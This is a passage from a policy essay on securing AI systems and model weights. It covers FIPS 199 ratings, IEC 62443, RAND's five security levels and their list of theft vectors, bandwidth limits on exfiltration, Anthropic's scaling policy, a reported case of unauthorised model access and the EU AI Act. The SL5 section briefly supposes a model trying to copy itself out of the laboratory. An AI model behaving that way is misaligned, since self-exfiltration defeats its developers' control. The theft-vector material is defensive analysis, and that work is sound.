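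The calculation has two weaknesses. A thief with lasting access can steal each new insight as it appears and stay level with the leader indefinitely, so a long-term spy is much more damaging than a single leak. The eight-month figure also comes from a period when developers published many of their best ideas. If most of them stopped, each would have to rediscover more on its own, and secrets would last longer. But the leader would also lose access to the others' ideas, so it might not end up further ahead.

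Some insights are also much quicker to rediscover than others. Once a company sells a model that reasons before it answers, every competitor knows that this is possible and can start working on it. Keeping the general idea secret is then nearly useless, although the details of the training may still be valuable. Knowledge of what failed takes much longer to rediscover. A developer that spent a year on an approach that does not work has learned something useful that its products do not reveal. A rival could find it out only by repeating the failure or by talking to someone who worked on it.

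The objection is therefore a good reason to shorten the list of secrets, but not to abandon the list. A developer could apply the first two levels throughout the company and reserve formal compartments for insights that outsiders cannot see and would need a long time to discover. It should also give each secret a review date, and lift the restrictions once a rival has published the technique or is clearly using it.

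## How can security be matched to the criticality of an application?

A developer's list of secrets covers only what a thief could take. A hospital or electricity company also has to consider what happens if somebody tampers with its model or the model stops working. US federal agencies have had a common method for grading these harms since 2004, and the main US guidance on securing AI systems builds on it.

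### Rating the harm

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, applies to US federal systems outside national security. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency.

Under FIPS 199, an agency first lists the types of information in a system, such as sensor readings or staff records. For each type, it rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A low rating means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means serious harm, which can include injuries as long as they do not threaten anyone's life. High means severe or catastrophic harm, including deaths. Together these ratings give the system's security category (SC):

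SC = {(confidentiality, *c*), (integrity, *i*), (availability, *a*)}

The agency sets *c* to the highest confidentiality rating of any type of information in the system, and sets *i* and *a* the same way for integrity and availability. Public information needs no confidentiality rating, but a whole system always rates at least low on all three because it contains information such as passwords.

A second standard, FIPS 200 (2006), reduces the three ratings to one:

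overall impact = max(*c*, *i*, *a*)

A system is therefore high-impact if any of its three ratings is high, and low-impact only if all three are low. The overall rating determines the baseline, the set of controls the agency starts from. NIST publishes one baseline for each level, drawn from SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls. Agencies then adjust the baseline to suit the system.

Taking the maximum a second time discards useful information. A system that must stay secret but can safely fail gets the same baseline as one that anybody may read but that must never fail. NIST defends the shortcut by arguing that the three properties depend on each other. For example, an intruder who reads an administrator's password can use it to alter the system or shut it down. This is a good argument for passwords and keys but a weaker one for model weights, because copying the weights does not let a thief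 change those on the server. NIST does let agencies scale back controls that serve only one property if that property was originally rated lower than the system as a whole and a risk assessment supports the change.

Weights are also hard to classify in the first step. For simplicity, NIST has agencies rate a system's information and assume that this covers the worst that could happen to its programs. Weights are stored like information but determine what the program does. An agency that treats them as part of the software could leave them out of the ratings, so it should list them as a separate type of information.

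### Three applications, rated

A film recommender holds viewing histories, a catalogue and the model's weights. Confidentiality is rated moderate for the viewing histories, because they can reveal a person's politics or sexuality and a leak could do serious harm. It is rated low for the weights, since a competitor with a copy would gain a little and customers would lose nothing. Integrity and availability are also rated low, because tampering with the model leads to bad suggestions, and if the model fails, the company can show everyone the most popular films.

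The hospital's triage model holds patient records, which rate moderate for confidentiality. Its weights also rate moderate, because an attacker might reconstruct some of those records from them. Integrity rates high, since a false score could kill a patient. Availability rates moderate as long as nurses can sort patients by hand. If they lose that skill, the rating should rise to high, even if the model hasn't changed.

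An example in NIST's FIPS 199, a control system that distributes power to a large military installation, is closely comparable to the model that balances load on an electricity grid. The control system's sensor readings need no confidentiality but rate high for integrity and availability, while its routine administrative information rates low on all three. Taking the highest rating in each category gives the system low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could learn how the system works.

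The same reasoning applies to the grid model. False readings, altered weights or a failure during high demand could cause a blackout. Copying the weights would not directly cause one, though it might help someone plan an attack.

| Application | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Hospital triage model | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
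| Grid-balancing model | Moderate (raised from low) | High | High | High |

These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might change one or two of them by a level. Still, the film recommender and the grid model have the same confidentiality rating, although they differ most in criticality. For the recommender, confidentiality matters mainly for its customers' data and hardly at all for its model.

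### What "more critical, more encrypted" would buy

NIST's baselines require more protection for more critical systems, but not always more encryption. The requirement for agencies to encrypt stored data is absent from the low baseline and begins at the moderate one. The high baseline adds measures such as an automatic response to tampering and a deadline for restoring the system after a failure, but no stronger encryption of stored data.

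Suppose the electricity company can afford one security project this year. It could run the grid model in a trusted execution environment with a remote key broker, to stop anyone copying the weights. Or it could build a simple separate controller that rejects commands outside safe limits and takes over if the model stops. Someone following the rule would choose the first project. The protected hardware would also guard against some tampering, but it would not stop a poisoned update that the supplier had unknowingly approved, or help if a fault at the broker kept the model from restarting. The separate controller would limit the damage in both cases, and if the model made a mistake.

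The best argument for the rule is that an attacker with a copy of the grid model could search in private for a set of false readings that makes the model overload a power line, and then use it once. This danger is a good reason for the moderate rating, but secrecy only delays such an attack. The attacker might be able to practise on a similar model trained on public data, and the company could not change the weights quickly after a leak. Limits on what the model can command would still work after the attacker had read everything.

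Some critical systems also need secrecy, such as the bank's fraud detector and, to a lesser degree, the triage model, because an attacker could make use of a copy. If a company cannot name such a use, the system's importance alone does not justify paying for more secrecy.

### Rating the attacker

Factories and utilities often use a different scale. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation. RAND's levels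 for model weights are also defined by the attacker each should stop.

The company divides its plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and chooses a target level for each. It can also set separate targets for seven kinds of requirement, including system integrity, data confidentiality and resource availability. The grid model's zone could have a target of 4 for integrity and availability but only 2 for confidentiality. The company doesn't have to reduce these targets to a single number, which avoids the problem with FIPS 200.

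A rating based on harm helps a company decide how much a defence is worth, but not which defences would be strong enough. Two hospitals could give their triage models the same rating even though only one is a likely target for a foreign state. A security level based on the attacker helps the company choose strong enough defences, but it becomes outdated sooner. The harm from a blackout changes little from year to year, but AI tools might let someone with general skills carry out an attack that required specialist knowledge when the company set its security level two years earlier.

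The two methods work best in sequence. The electricity company could first rate the harm for each property, then ask who would want to cause that harm and how well equipped they are. The film company would probably only need to consider ordinary criminals who want customer data. The electricity company has to consider states that might want to cause a blackout, which is why its integrity target is high.

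### Adapting the method to AI

US agencies and researchers have mostly kept the federal method and extended it to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft that Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, lists security outcomes for any organisation that uses AI. Its example systems range from demand forecasting in restaurants to load balancing in power grids. The draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3, and these priorities are the same for a restaurant as for a power grid.

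NIST received more than 1,400 comments. In April 2026, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed to drop the priorities altogether, partly because they differ between health care, retail and critical infrastructure. This seems right, since a general list cannot say how critical one organisation's use is. It does leave a small organisation with a long list and little idea where to start, and NIST described the priorities as a way to help with exactly that. The final answer may take a while. The project's page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments" after NIST renamed it in the autumn. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of AI.)

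In the same essay, NIST treats encrypting weights like encrypting any other stored data. Some commenters on the draft argued that language models need more than standard controls because attackers can extract their weights. Both are right, since ordinary encryption suits the stored file but does not prevent attackers from extracting weights through queries.

NIST is also writing overlays, which adjust its catalogue of controls for particular situations. An outline from NIST (2026) covers predictive AI and gives two examples, a model that uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants. The proposed controls include limits on who can use a model, measures to stop data leaving the network, integrity checks and fail-safe procedures.

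The outline assumes that every AI system has a moderate overall impact. That would suit the film recommender, but the triage and grid models are high-impact. Their owners would have to start from the high baseline and add the overlay, and might find some of its advice too weak. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and says it will revisit it. Writing separate advice for each security property might fix the problem, because a grid operator could then follow stricter advice on integrity without having to do the same for secrecy.

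NIST had planned to publish a full draft of this overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October 2026, the page for the project, now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline. NIST aims to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, go into more detail in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). They divide a system into its environment, platform, model and data, and match the threats to each part with controls from NIST's catalogue. For the grid model, this would separate an attack on the weights from an attack on the server. The two attacks may need different defences even when the same control covers both.

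Kressel and colleagues changed three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process. They left the step in which an agency rates its system largely alone, but one of their warnings affects it. They argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive too, because somebody may be able to extract the information. The FIPS 199 confidentiality rating for the weights should therefore be at least as high as the rating for the training data, unless the owner can show that the data cannot be recovered. A hospital that bought a general triage model with a low confidentiality rating would have to raise that rating to moderate after retraining the model on its own patients' data.

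The US Defense Department keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. Under its tailoring guide for AI, DoD (2025), teams rate a system by its mission, the information it handles and the effect of a failure. They must use CNSSI 1253, the rules for national security systems, which omit the second maximum in FIPS 200. A team can therefore choose controls for high integrity and availability without also choosing those for high confidentiality. CNSS, the committee behind these rules, has also written an overlay for industrial control systems, using the example of an electricity network where software manages loads in real time. The grid model would fit this scheme with few changes.

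The Defense Department says that confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns for AI systems, and worries about unauthorised people viewing "the model and its decision making". That worry makes sense for a model that identifies targets, because an enemy who could study it might learn how to hide from it, but less so for a model that orders spare parts. The spare-parts model might be just as important to a military campaign, but an enemy would gain more by corrupting its orders than by reading its weights, unless the weights revealed something about the army's plans.

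### One model with many uses

A criticality rating applies to a system in use, but one model can serve thousands of systems. The company that sells a language model may not know whether a customer uses it to write advertisements or to summarise patients' notes.

The Defense Department's approach is to assess a model once and separately rate each system that uses it. Its guide recommends a secure catalogue from which teams can take models for different missions. The evidence from the model's assessment goes into the security file of every system that hosts it. A team with a critical mission can add controls without imposing them on other teams.

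This works for availability, because the critical user can run a spare copy. It does not fully work for integrity, since one tampered update reaches every customer. The supplier should therefore protect the integrity of the weights to the level its most critical customer needs. Signing and testing a new version costs about the same however many customers receive it, which weakens any objection film companies might have to paying for a hospital's security. Individual users are responsible for the expensive measures, such as standby servers and night staff.

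A system can also be critical because many organisations use it, even if each use is minor. If 10,000 companies use the same assistant to sort their email, each may reasonably rate its criticality as low, but an attacker who altered the assistant could disrupt all of them at once. No single customer can see that risk, so the supplier has to rate the system by the combined harm.

A stolen copy of a model is worth the same to the thief whichever customer it came from. The developer should therefore base the confidentiality rating of the weights on the model's capabilities and training data, not on how customers use it.

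### A use that becomes critical later

Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts how many beds will be free the next day, and uses it to plan cleaning shifts. It rates the model's criticality as low. A year later, managers also use the prediction to decide whether to send ambulances to another hospital. A wrong prediction could now delay urgent treatment.

The Defense Department recommends that teams review a system's outputs and consider whether to change its rating at least every time they renew its authorisation. That would catch a model that had begun to handle a new kind of data. It might miss the bed model, because the output is still one number a day and only people's reliance on it has changed. A better review would also cover who uses the output and what they would do without it. Some changes should trigger an immediate review, such as connecting the output to another system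 or removing the person who used to approve each decision.

The hospital may then lack the logs and training data records that a critical system needs. These are cheap to keep, so they are worth having even for a system with a low rating, while spare servers can wait until they are needed. The hospital should not use the bed model for ambulance decisions until it has added the missing controls.

A supplier has less control over how customers use its model. It can list permitted uses in a contract, but it may not learn about a new use until something goes wrong, and it cannot withdraw an open-weight model. Whoever puts a model to a new use is usually the first to know about it, so they are the best choice to be responsible for the new rating.

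### A low-stakes system connected to a critical one

An electricity company might offer a phone app that predicts each household's consumption and suggests when to run the washing machine. On its own, the app has low integrity and availability requirements. But it shares a network with the grid model and sends that model a forecast of total demand every hour.

An intruder could use the app as a way into the network. FIPS 199 partly deals with this by requiring agencies to protect passwords, encryption keys and routing tables as strongly as the most critical information on the system. Under IEC 62443, the company would put the app and the grid model in different zones and control the connection between them, possibly with a device that lets data travel only from the app to the grid. Separating them this way is usually much cheaper than raising the whole app to the grid's security level, and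 it leaves the developers free to release new features every week.

Isolation does not help if the attacker sends false data through the permitted connection. If someone altered the app to predict far too little demand, the grid model might schedule too few power stations. The company therefore has to rate the forecast by how the grid model uses it, so the forecast's integrity rating could be high even though the app is unimportant to its users.

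The company can avoid this by limiting the forecast's influence. For example, the grid model could compare the forecast with substation readings and ignore it if it differs from them by more than 5%. A false forecast could then shift the schedule only slightly, so the app could keep a lower rating. The company would have to test whether a steady error just under 5% is harmless, because an attacker who learned the limit would stay below it.

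### When encryption takes too long

Encryption can conflict with availability when a system has to respond quickly. How serious the conflict is depends on which kind of encryption the company uses and where.

Suppose the grid model sends new settings to power stations every four seconds and takes a tenth of a second to calculate them. Running it in a trusted execution environment might slow it by 11%, the top of the range that Chrapek and colleagues measured for TDX on a single processor. That would add 11 milliseconds, so the settings would still be ready well within four seconds. Homomorphic encryption can be up to 10,000 times slower, in which case the calculation would take nearly 17 minutes. Encrypting the stored weights would delay only a restart, and the company can avoid most of that delay by keeping a second copy of the model loaded.

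When a fault occurs on a power grid, devices in a substation exchange messages to disconnect the damaged line, and the fastest of these must arrive within about four milliseconds. The 2007 edition of IEC 62351-6, an International Electrotechnical Commission security standard for such messages, advised against encrypting them. A modern processor can encrypt a short message in far less than four milliseconds, but substations contain many older devices with little computing power, and utilities keep them for decades.

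The messages still need protection from forgery, since a false one could disconnect a healthy line. An authentication tag lets the receiving device detect a forged message without encrypting the message. An eavesdropper could learn that a switch had opened, but this is much less useful than being able to open it. Where a device is too slow to check a tag, the utility can keep the messages on a separate network inside the substation and replace the oldest devices first.

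Under IEC 62443, security measures must not interfere with the essential functions of a system that needs high availability, unless a risk assessment supports it. For a power grid, this means keeping the AI model out of the fastest decisions. Simple protective devices should disconnect damaged lines whether or not the model is running. The model can adjust the power stations a few seconds later, when there is time to encrypt its commands.

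## What would it take to protect the most capable models?

The electricity company can limit the damage its model could do by restricting what it controls. The developer of a frontier model cannot restrict how a stolen copy is used, so the weights need protection that matches what a thief could do with them.

Anthropic and an industry task force both measure this protection on the SL1 to SL5 scale that RAND proposed in 2024. RAND built the scale by working out how someone might steal a model's weights and who would be able to.

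### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors. They included an attack if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to become practical, or if several experts said they knew of cases that were not public.

| Kind of attack | Number | Example |
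|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
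| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a computer |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a vendor that holds useful information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Encryption helps against only some of these attacks, and some of the tools attackers use are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

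The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned the defence against an attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if amateurs scored 1 for an attack and professional opportunists scored 3, the defence would belong in SL2. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for any attacker less capable than state hackers.

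RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that the attacker would get them. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Each score covers a single operation, so the chance of success is higher for an attacker who can try many times.

### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of how it protects the weights |
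|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits, logs, and encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing when available |
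| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | An isolated network to which staff may not connect outside devices |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers them as a starting point for a company's security team and says they are not a complete standard.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Such a company might keep out a skilled hacker for years and still lose its model to an unhappy engineer. The step from SL2 to SL3 is therefore especially important for a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

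A company also has to apply its chosen level wherever the weights are. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, a public service, and a customer's own servers. A thief will look for the weakest setting, so a company that guards its training cluster at SL4 but keeps a research copy at SL2 is in effect protected only at SL2.

### SL3: criminals and insiders

Under SL3, an employee who uses the model should not be able to copy it. For example, a researcher testing how the model handles legal questions sends them through a small program that returns answers and has no command for downloading the weights. If the research requires more access, other people have to approve it. The company also reduces the number of employees with any access to the weights, which helps against outsiders too, since hackers often break in by stealing an employee's login.

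RAND tells companies to assume that someone will get past the first defence. It therefore asks for two independent layers of security and for honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch. RAND also says companies must check their suppliers, including those that provide air conditioning.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The number of attack vectors is close to the 30 that remain in the 2024 scores after excluding the eight attacks that probably only states could carry out.

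RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months, but no company has yet shown that this is achievable. A company starting from nothing would have to introduce about five controls a week to finish in a year. However, a frontier developer will already have many of them, and some only require changing settings. Because each control comes from a public catalogue, an auditor can check them one at a time, which is much easier than judging whether a company's protections are "proportionate".

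### SL5: a laboratory with no internet connection

SL5 would take years to prepare. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The draft covers the parts that companies must plan furthest ahead, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

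The draft is mainly for a company whose models can do nearly all of its AI research. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier models had to be online to serve customers, which makes them hard to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model this capable to earn the company more by doing internal research than by serving customers, so the company could afford to disconnect it. If they are wrong, SL5 will cost much more than they expect, because the company will have to give up revenue or build a separate, less capable model to sell.

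The whole research network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Within it, the weights stay in *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated areas that each occupy a single building. If the model writes a program to test a new training method, the program can run immediately on a confined machine with few privileges in the wider network, but the company must test and sign it before it can run in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave.

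The chips in the enclave have to protect the weights even from the server that houses the chips. Each chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally and encrypts anything it sends back. Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, and chip makers do not promise to withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data. Laboratories would have to ask manufacturers for better protection years before they needed it.

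The draft borrows its building requirements from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The rooms have soundproofing, shielding against radio signals, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Wireless devices are banned. Only staff in the most thoroughly vetted of five tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval, which the company can enforce by giving each person only part of a key.

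An air gap does not keep out poisoned data, because the laboratory still has to bring in training data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. They admit that the best current screening cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers.

They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a foreign intelligence service without the government's help. Another open question is whether two encryption devices from different suppliers are enough to make a long-distance link between two sites safe. If they are not, staff will have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted disks. Companies that train a model across several data centres constantly exchange updates between them, so they might have to redesign their training around a daily delivery of disks,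 or give up training across sites.

The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as another kind of insider threat. Many of the same defences would help against it, but this version includes none designed specifically for this threat.

### How long would it take to send the weights out?

The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is physical, so an attacker who controls all the software still cannot exceed it. The time needed to send out a model is

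*t* = 8*Nb* / *r*

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bytes per weight, and *r* is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 185 days.

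The slower connection is still useful. An English word with its space takes up about 6 bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words per second, enough for 500 copies of a model to each write 40 words a second. That might suit a research laboratory but not a public service with millions of users.

However, a thief could shrink the model before sending it. Developers often do this by storing each weight less precisely, which usually reduces the model's quality.

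| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The same weights at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A distilled model with 70 billion weights at half a byte each | 35 gigabytes | 4.7 minutes | 3.2 days |

The distilled model is the most worrying case, but a thief who trained it inside the laboratory would need a lot of computing power and, in an enclave, signed code. Training it outside would mean sending out the original model's answers, which also takes time on a slow connection. Part of a model is of little use by itself, but it could be much more useful to a thief who already had an earlier version and needed only the weights that had changed.

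A thief could also use several connections at once. Ten connections of 1 megabit per second each would cut the transfer time from 185 days to less than 19, so the company has to limit the total rate, not just the rate of each connection. The calculation does not apply to somebody who walks out with a disk, which is one reason for the guards and the two-person rule.

But a thief who filled the whole connection for months would be easy to notice. Hiding in a tenth of the normal traffic would stretch the theft of the full file to about five years. The limit delays theft, which gives the company time to notice the thief, but only if somebody is watching the connection. Thiergart and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they say it prevents theft even if other defences fail.

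### What Anthropic promises

RAND noted that by 2024 several laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published policies that tied safety measures to what a model can do, but it found no concrete plans for security measures in them at the time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is more specific. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

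| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
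| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work that AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

A further threshold concerns models that might commit sabotage themselves, and there the recommendations are mostly about monitoring and restricting the model.

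These thresholds are rightly based on capability, but the weakness is in the middle column. For a model that could help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends about SL4 for the industry but promises only to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It argues that if one company paused development to build better defences, less careful competitors would overtake it. It does promise to delay development if it has a model past the automated research threshold, clearly leads its competitors, and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

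Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards, and a company can meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. In May 2025, according to its change log, Anthropic (2026) excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the threats ASL-3 security must stop. ASL-3 still includes some protection against insiders. The controls Anthropic planned in October 2024 included temporary access to weights, approval by several people, and fake weights as a trap.

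SL4 also looks too low for the last threshold. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft would not help attackers cause a catastrophe, even attackers backed by the strongest states. RAND defines SL4 as stopping those states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones, and a model that could replace a whole research laboratory would surely be a top priority. Anthropic's recommendation does not cover states bound by a credible safety agreement, but without such an agreement, SL5 seems the better match.

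### What do outsiders know?

Outsiders depend heavily on Anthropic's own account of its security. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with sensitive details removed. Its policy requires an outside review if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review at other times, but that review may be private. About once a year, a separate outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they work.

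Anthropic also grades its own progress. *Previous goals*, an archive of its targets, lists a goal on testing its safeguards against misuse as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. In April, the company announced that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects. It is easy to verify that a project has started, but that is little evidence of how hard the weights are to steal.

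According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current security practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5, and companies on their present path will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The group works with laboratory security staff, so it is probably well informed, but it also exists to persuade companies to do more. Its judgement does not show whether a particular company is at SL2 or SL4.

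### The Mythos incident

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. A few members of a private online forum began using it the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

Bloomberg also reported, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The members reportedly kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks.

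The Mythos incident was unauthorised use of a model and, as far as the reports show, not a theft of its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems, and CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no sign of a breach of its own systems. The difference between use and theft matters because Anthropic can still cut off the user, read the logs and filter the answers, which it could not do with a stolen copy.

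Unauthorised access can still do serious harm. A hostile user could have searched for flaws in a bank's software before Anthropic noticed, or collected answers to train another model. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so somebody was likely to misuse it. He also said China must already have access if a random forum did, but that is a guess and a weaker argument.

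The incident shows that guessing can defeat a defence that depends partly on keeping a location secret. It does not show how well Anthropic protects its weights, because the group did not need to touch them. An SL5 network would have kept the group out, because no supplier could have connected to it from outside. But it would also have kept out the companies using Mythos to improve their security. Mozilla says the model helped it find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

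### Can anyone reach SL5?

There are good reasons to doubt it. RAND's examples of serious breaches include several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, and some of these organisations had far more experience of keeping secrets than an AI company has. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A laboratory could therefore believe it had reached SL5 while a foreign state already had access to its systems. RAND also mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and a company would find it much harder to keep the weights from its own government if that government wanted them.

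Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. Even this may be too optimistic until the chips exist and someone has solved the vetting problem. But a company that aims for SL5 and misses would still be much harder to steal from than it is today. The bandwidth limit, for example, hinders every thief who uses the network, even if the vetting is poor. It would be more dangerous to assume SL5 has been achieved and train a model that is safe to have only if nobody can steal it.

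### Would it slow research too much?

SL5 would slow research. Engineers could no longer try ideas directly on the weights, and those in a distant office would need a secure room to work in. Safety research would slow too, because interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to the weights and would have to test and sign every new tool before using it.

The draft reduces the burden by applying the strictest rules only in the enclaves and letting experiments run freely elsewhere in the isolated network. Companies also don't have to work this way yet. They can order the chips and design the buildings now, and move in when a model nears the threshold. This seems better than imposing SL5 immediately or waiting, although a company that prepares and never needs SL5 will have wasted a lot of money.

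Whether the delay is acceptable depends partly on competitors. If all the leading laboratories adopted the same rules, none would fall behind the others. A company that adopted them alone might lose its lead, but it might also lose its lead overnight if it neglected security and someone stole its models.

### What if rivals soon catch up?

A rival that steals a model's weights, like one that steals know-how, gains only the time it would have needed to catch up. If that is six months, and the rival already has its own data centres and researchers, preventing the theft may not be worth making staff work in windowless offices.

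Many thieves, such as criminal gangs and small states, could not catch up at all because they cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But they might be able to afford to run a stolen model. They may be the most worrying thieves if the model could help make biological weapons, and SL3 and SL4 would stop many of them. Six months could also matter a great deal if the model automates AI research, because the thief could use it to build the next model.

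A short lead also makes the bandwidth limit more valuable. If a thief needs 185 days to copy a model and rivals will match it in six months, the thief gains almost nothing. Delaying the theft is then nearly as good as preventing it, and much easier.

Companies should lower a model's security level once others can get the same capabilities elsewhere. RAND says there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model after its developer has published the weights. The same is largely true once somebody else publishes an equally capable model, although the developer may still want to protect its training data and its customers from tampering. Guarding an old model at SL5 would take up vetted staff and secure space that the newest model needs.

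## What security does the law require?

RAND's security levels and the UK government's Code of Practice are voluntary, but some legislation now covers the same subject and carries fines. These laws differ in what they protect and which companies they apply to. The European Union's AI Act bases its duties on how people use a system and adds separate ones for the most capable models, while American state laws base theirs only on the model and its developer.

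### The AI Act's first scale: how people use a system

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. Most of its obligations apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the Act only requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. A film recommender has no security duty under the Act.

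Annex III names emergency patient triage, so the hospital's model is high-risk however simple it is. The annex also names safety components in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system that only optimises performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a failure of the grid model could black out a city, the model would probably still count, even if its supplier described it as an efficiency tool.

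The main security duty for high-risk systems is in Article 15. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This duty mostly protects integrity. The article also covers resilience against faults, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. Confidentiality attacks appear only in a list of AI-specific threats that suppliers must address "where appropriate", along with poisoned training data and deceptive inputs.

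Copying the grid model's weights does not alter its outputs, so Article 15 gives the supplier little reason to keep the weights secret unless a copy would help someone attack the system or recover private data. This is consistent with the grid model's ratings under FIPS 199.

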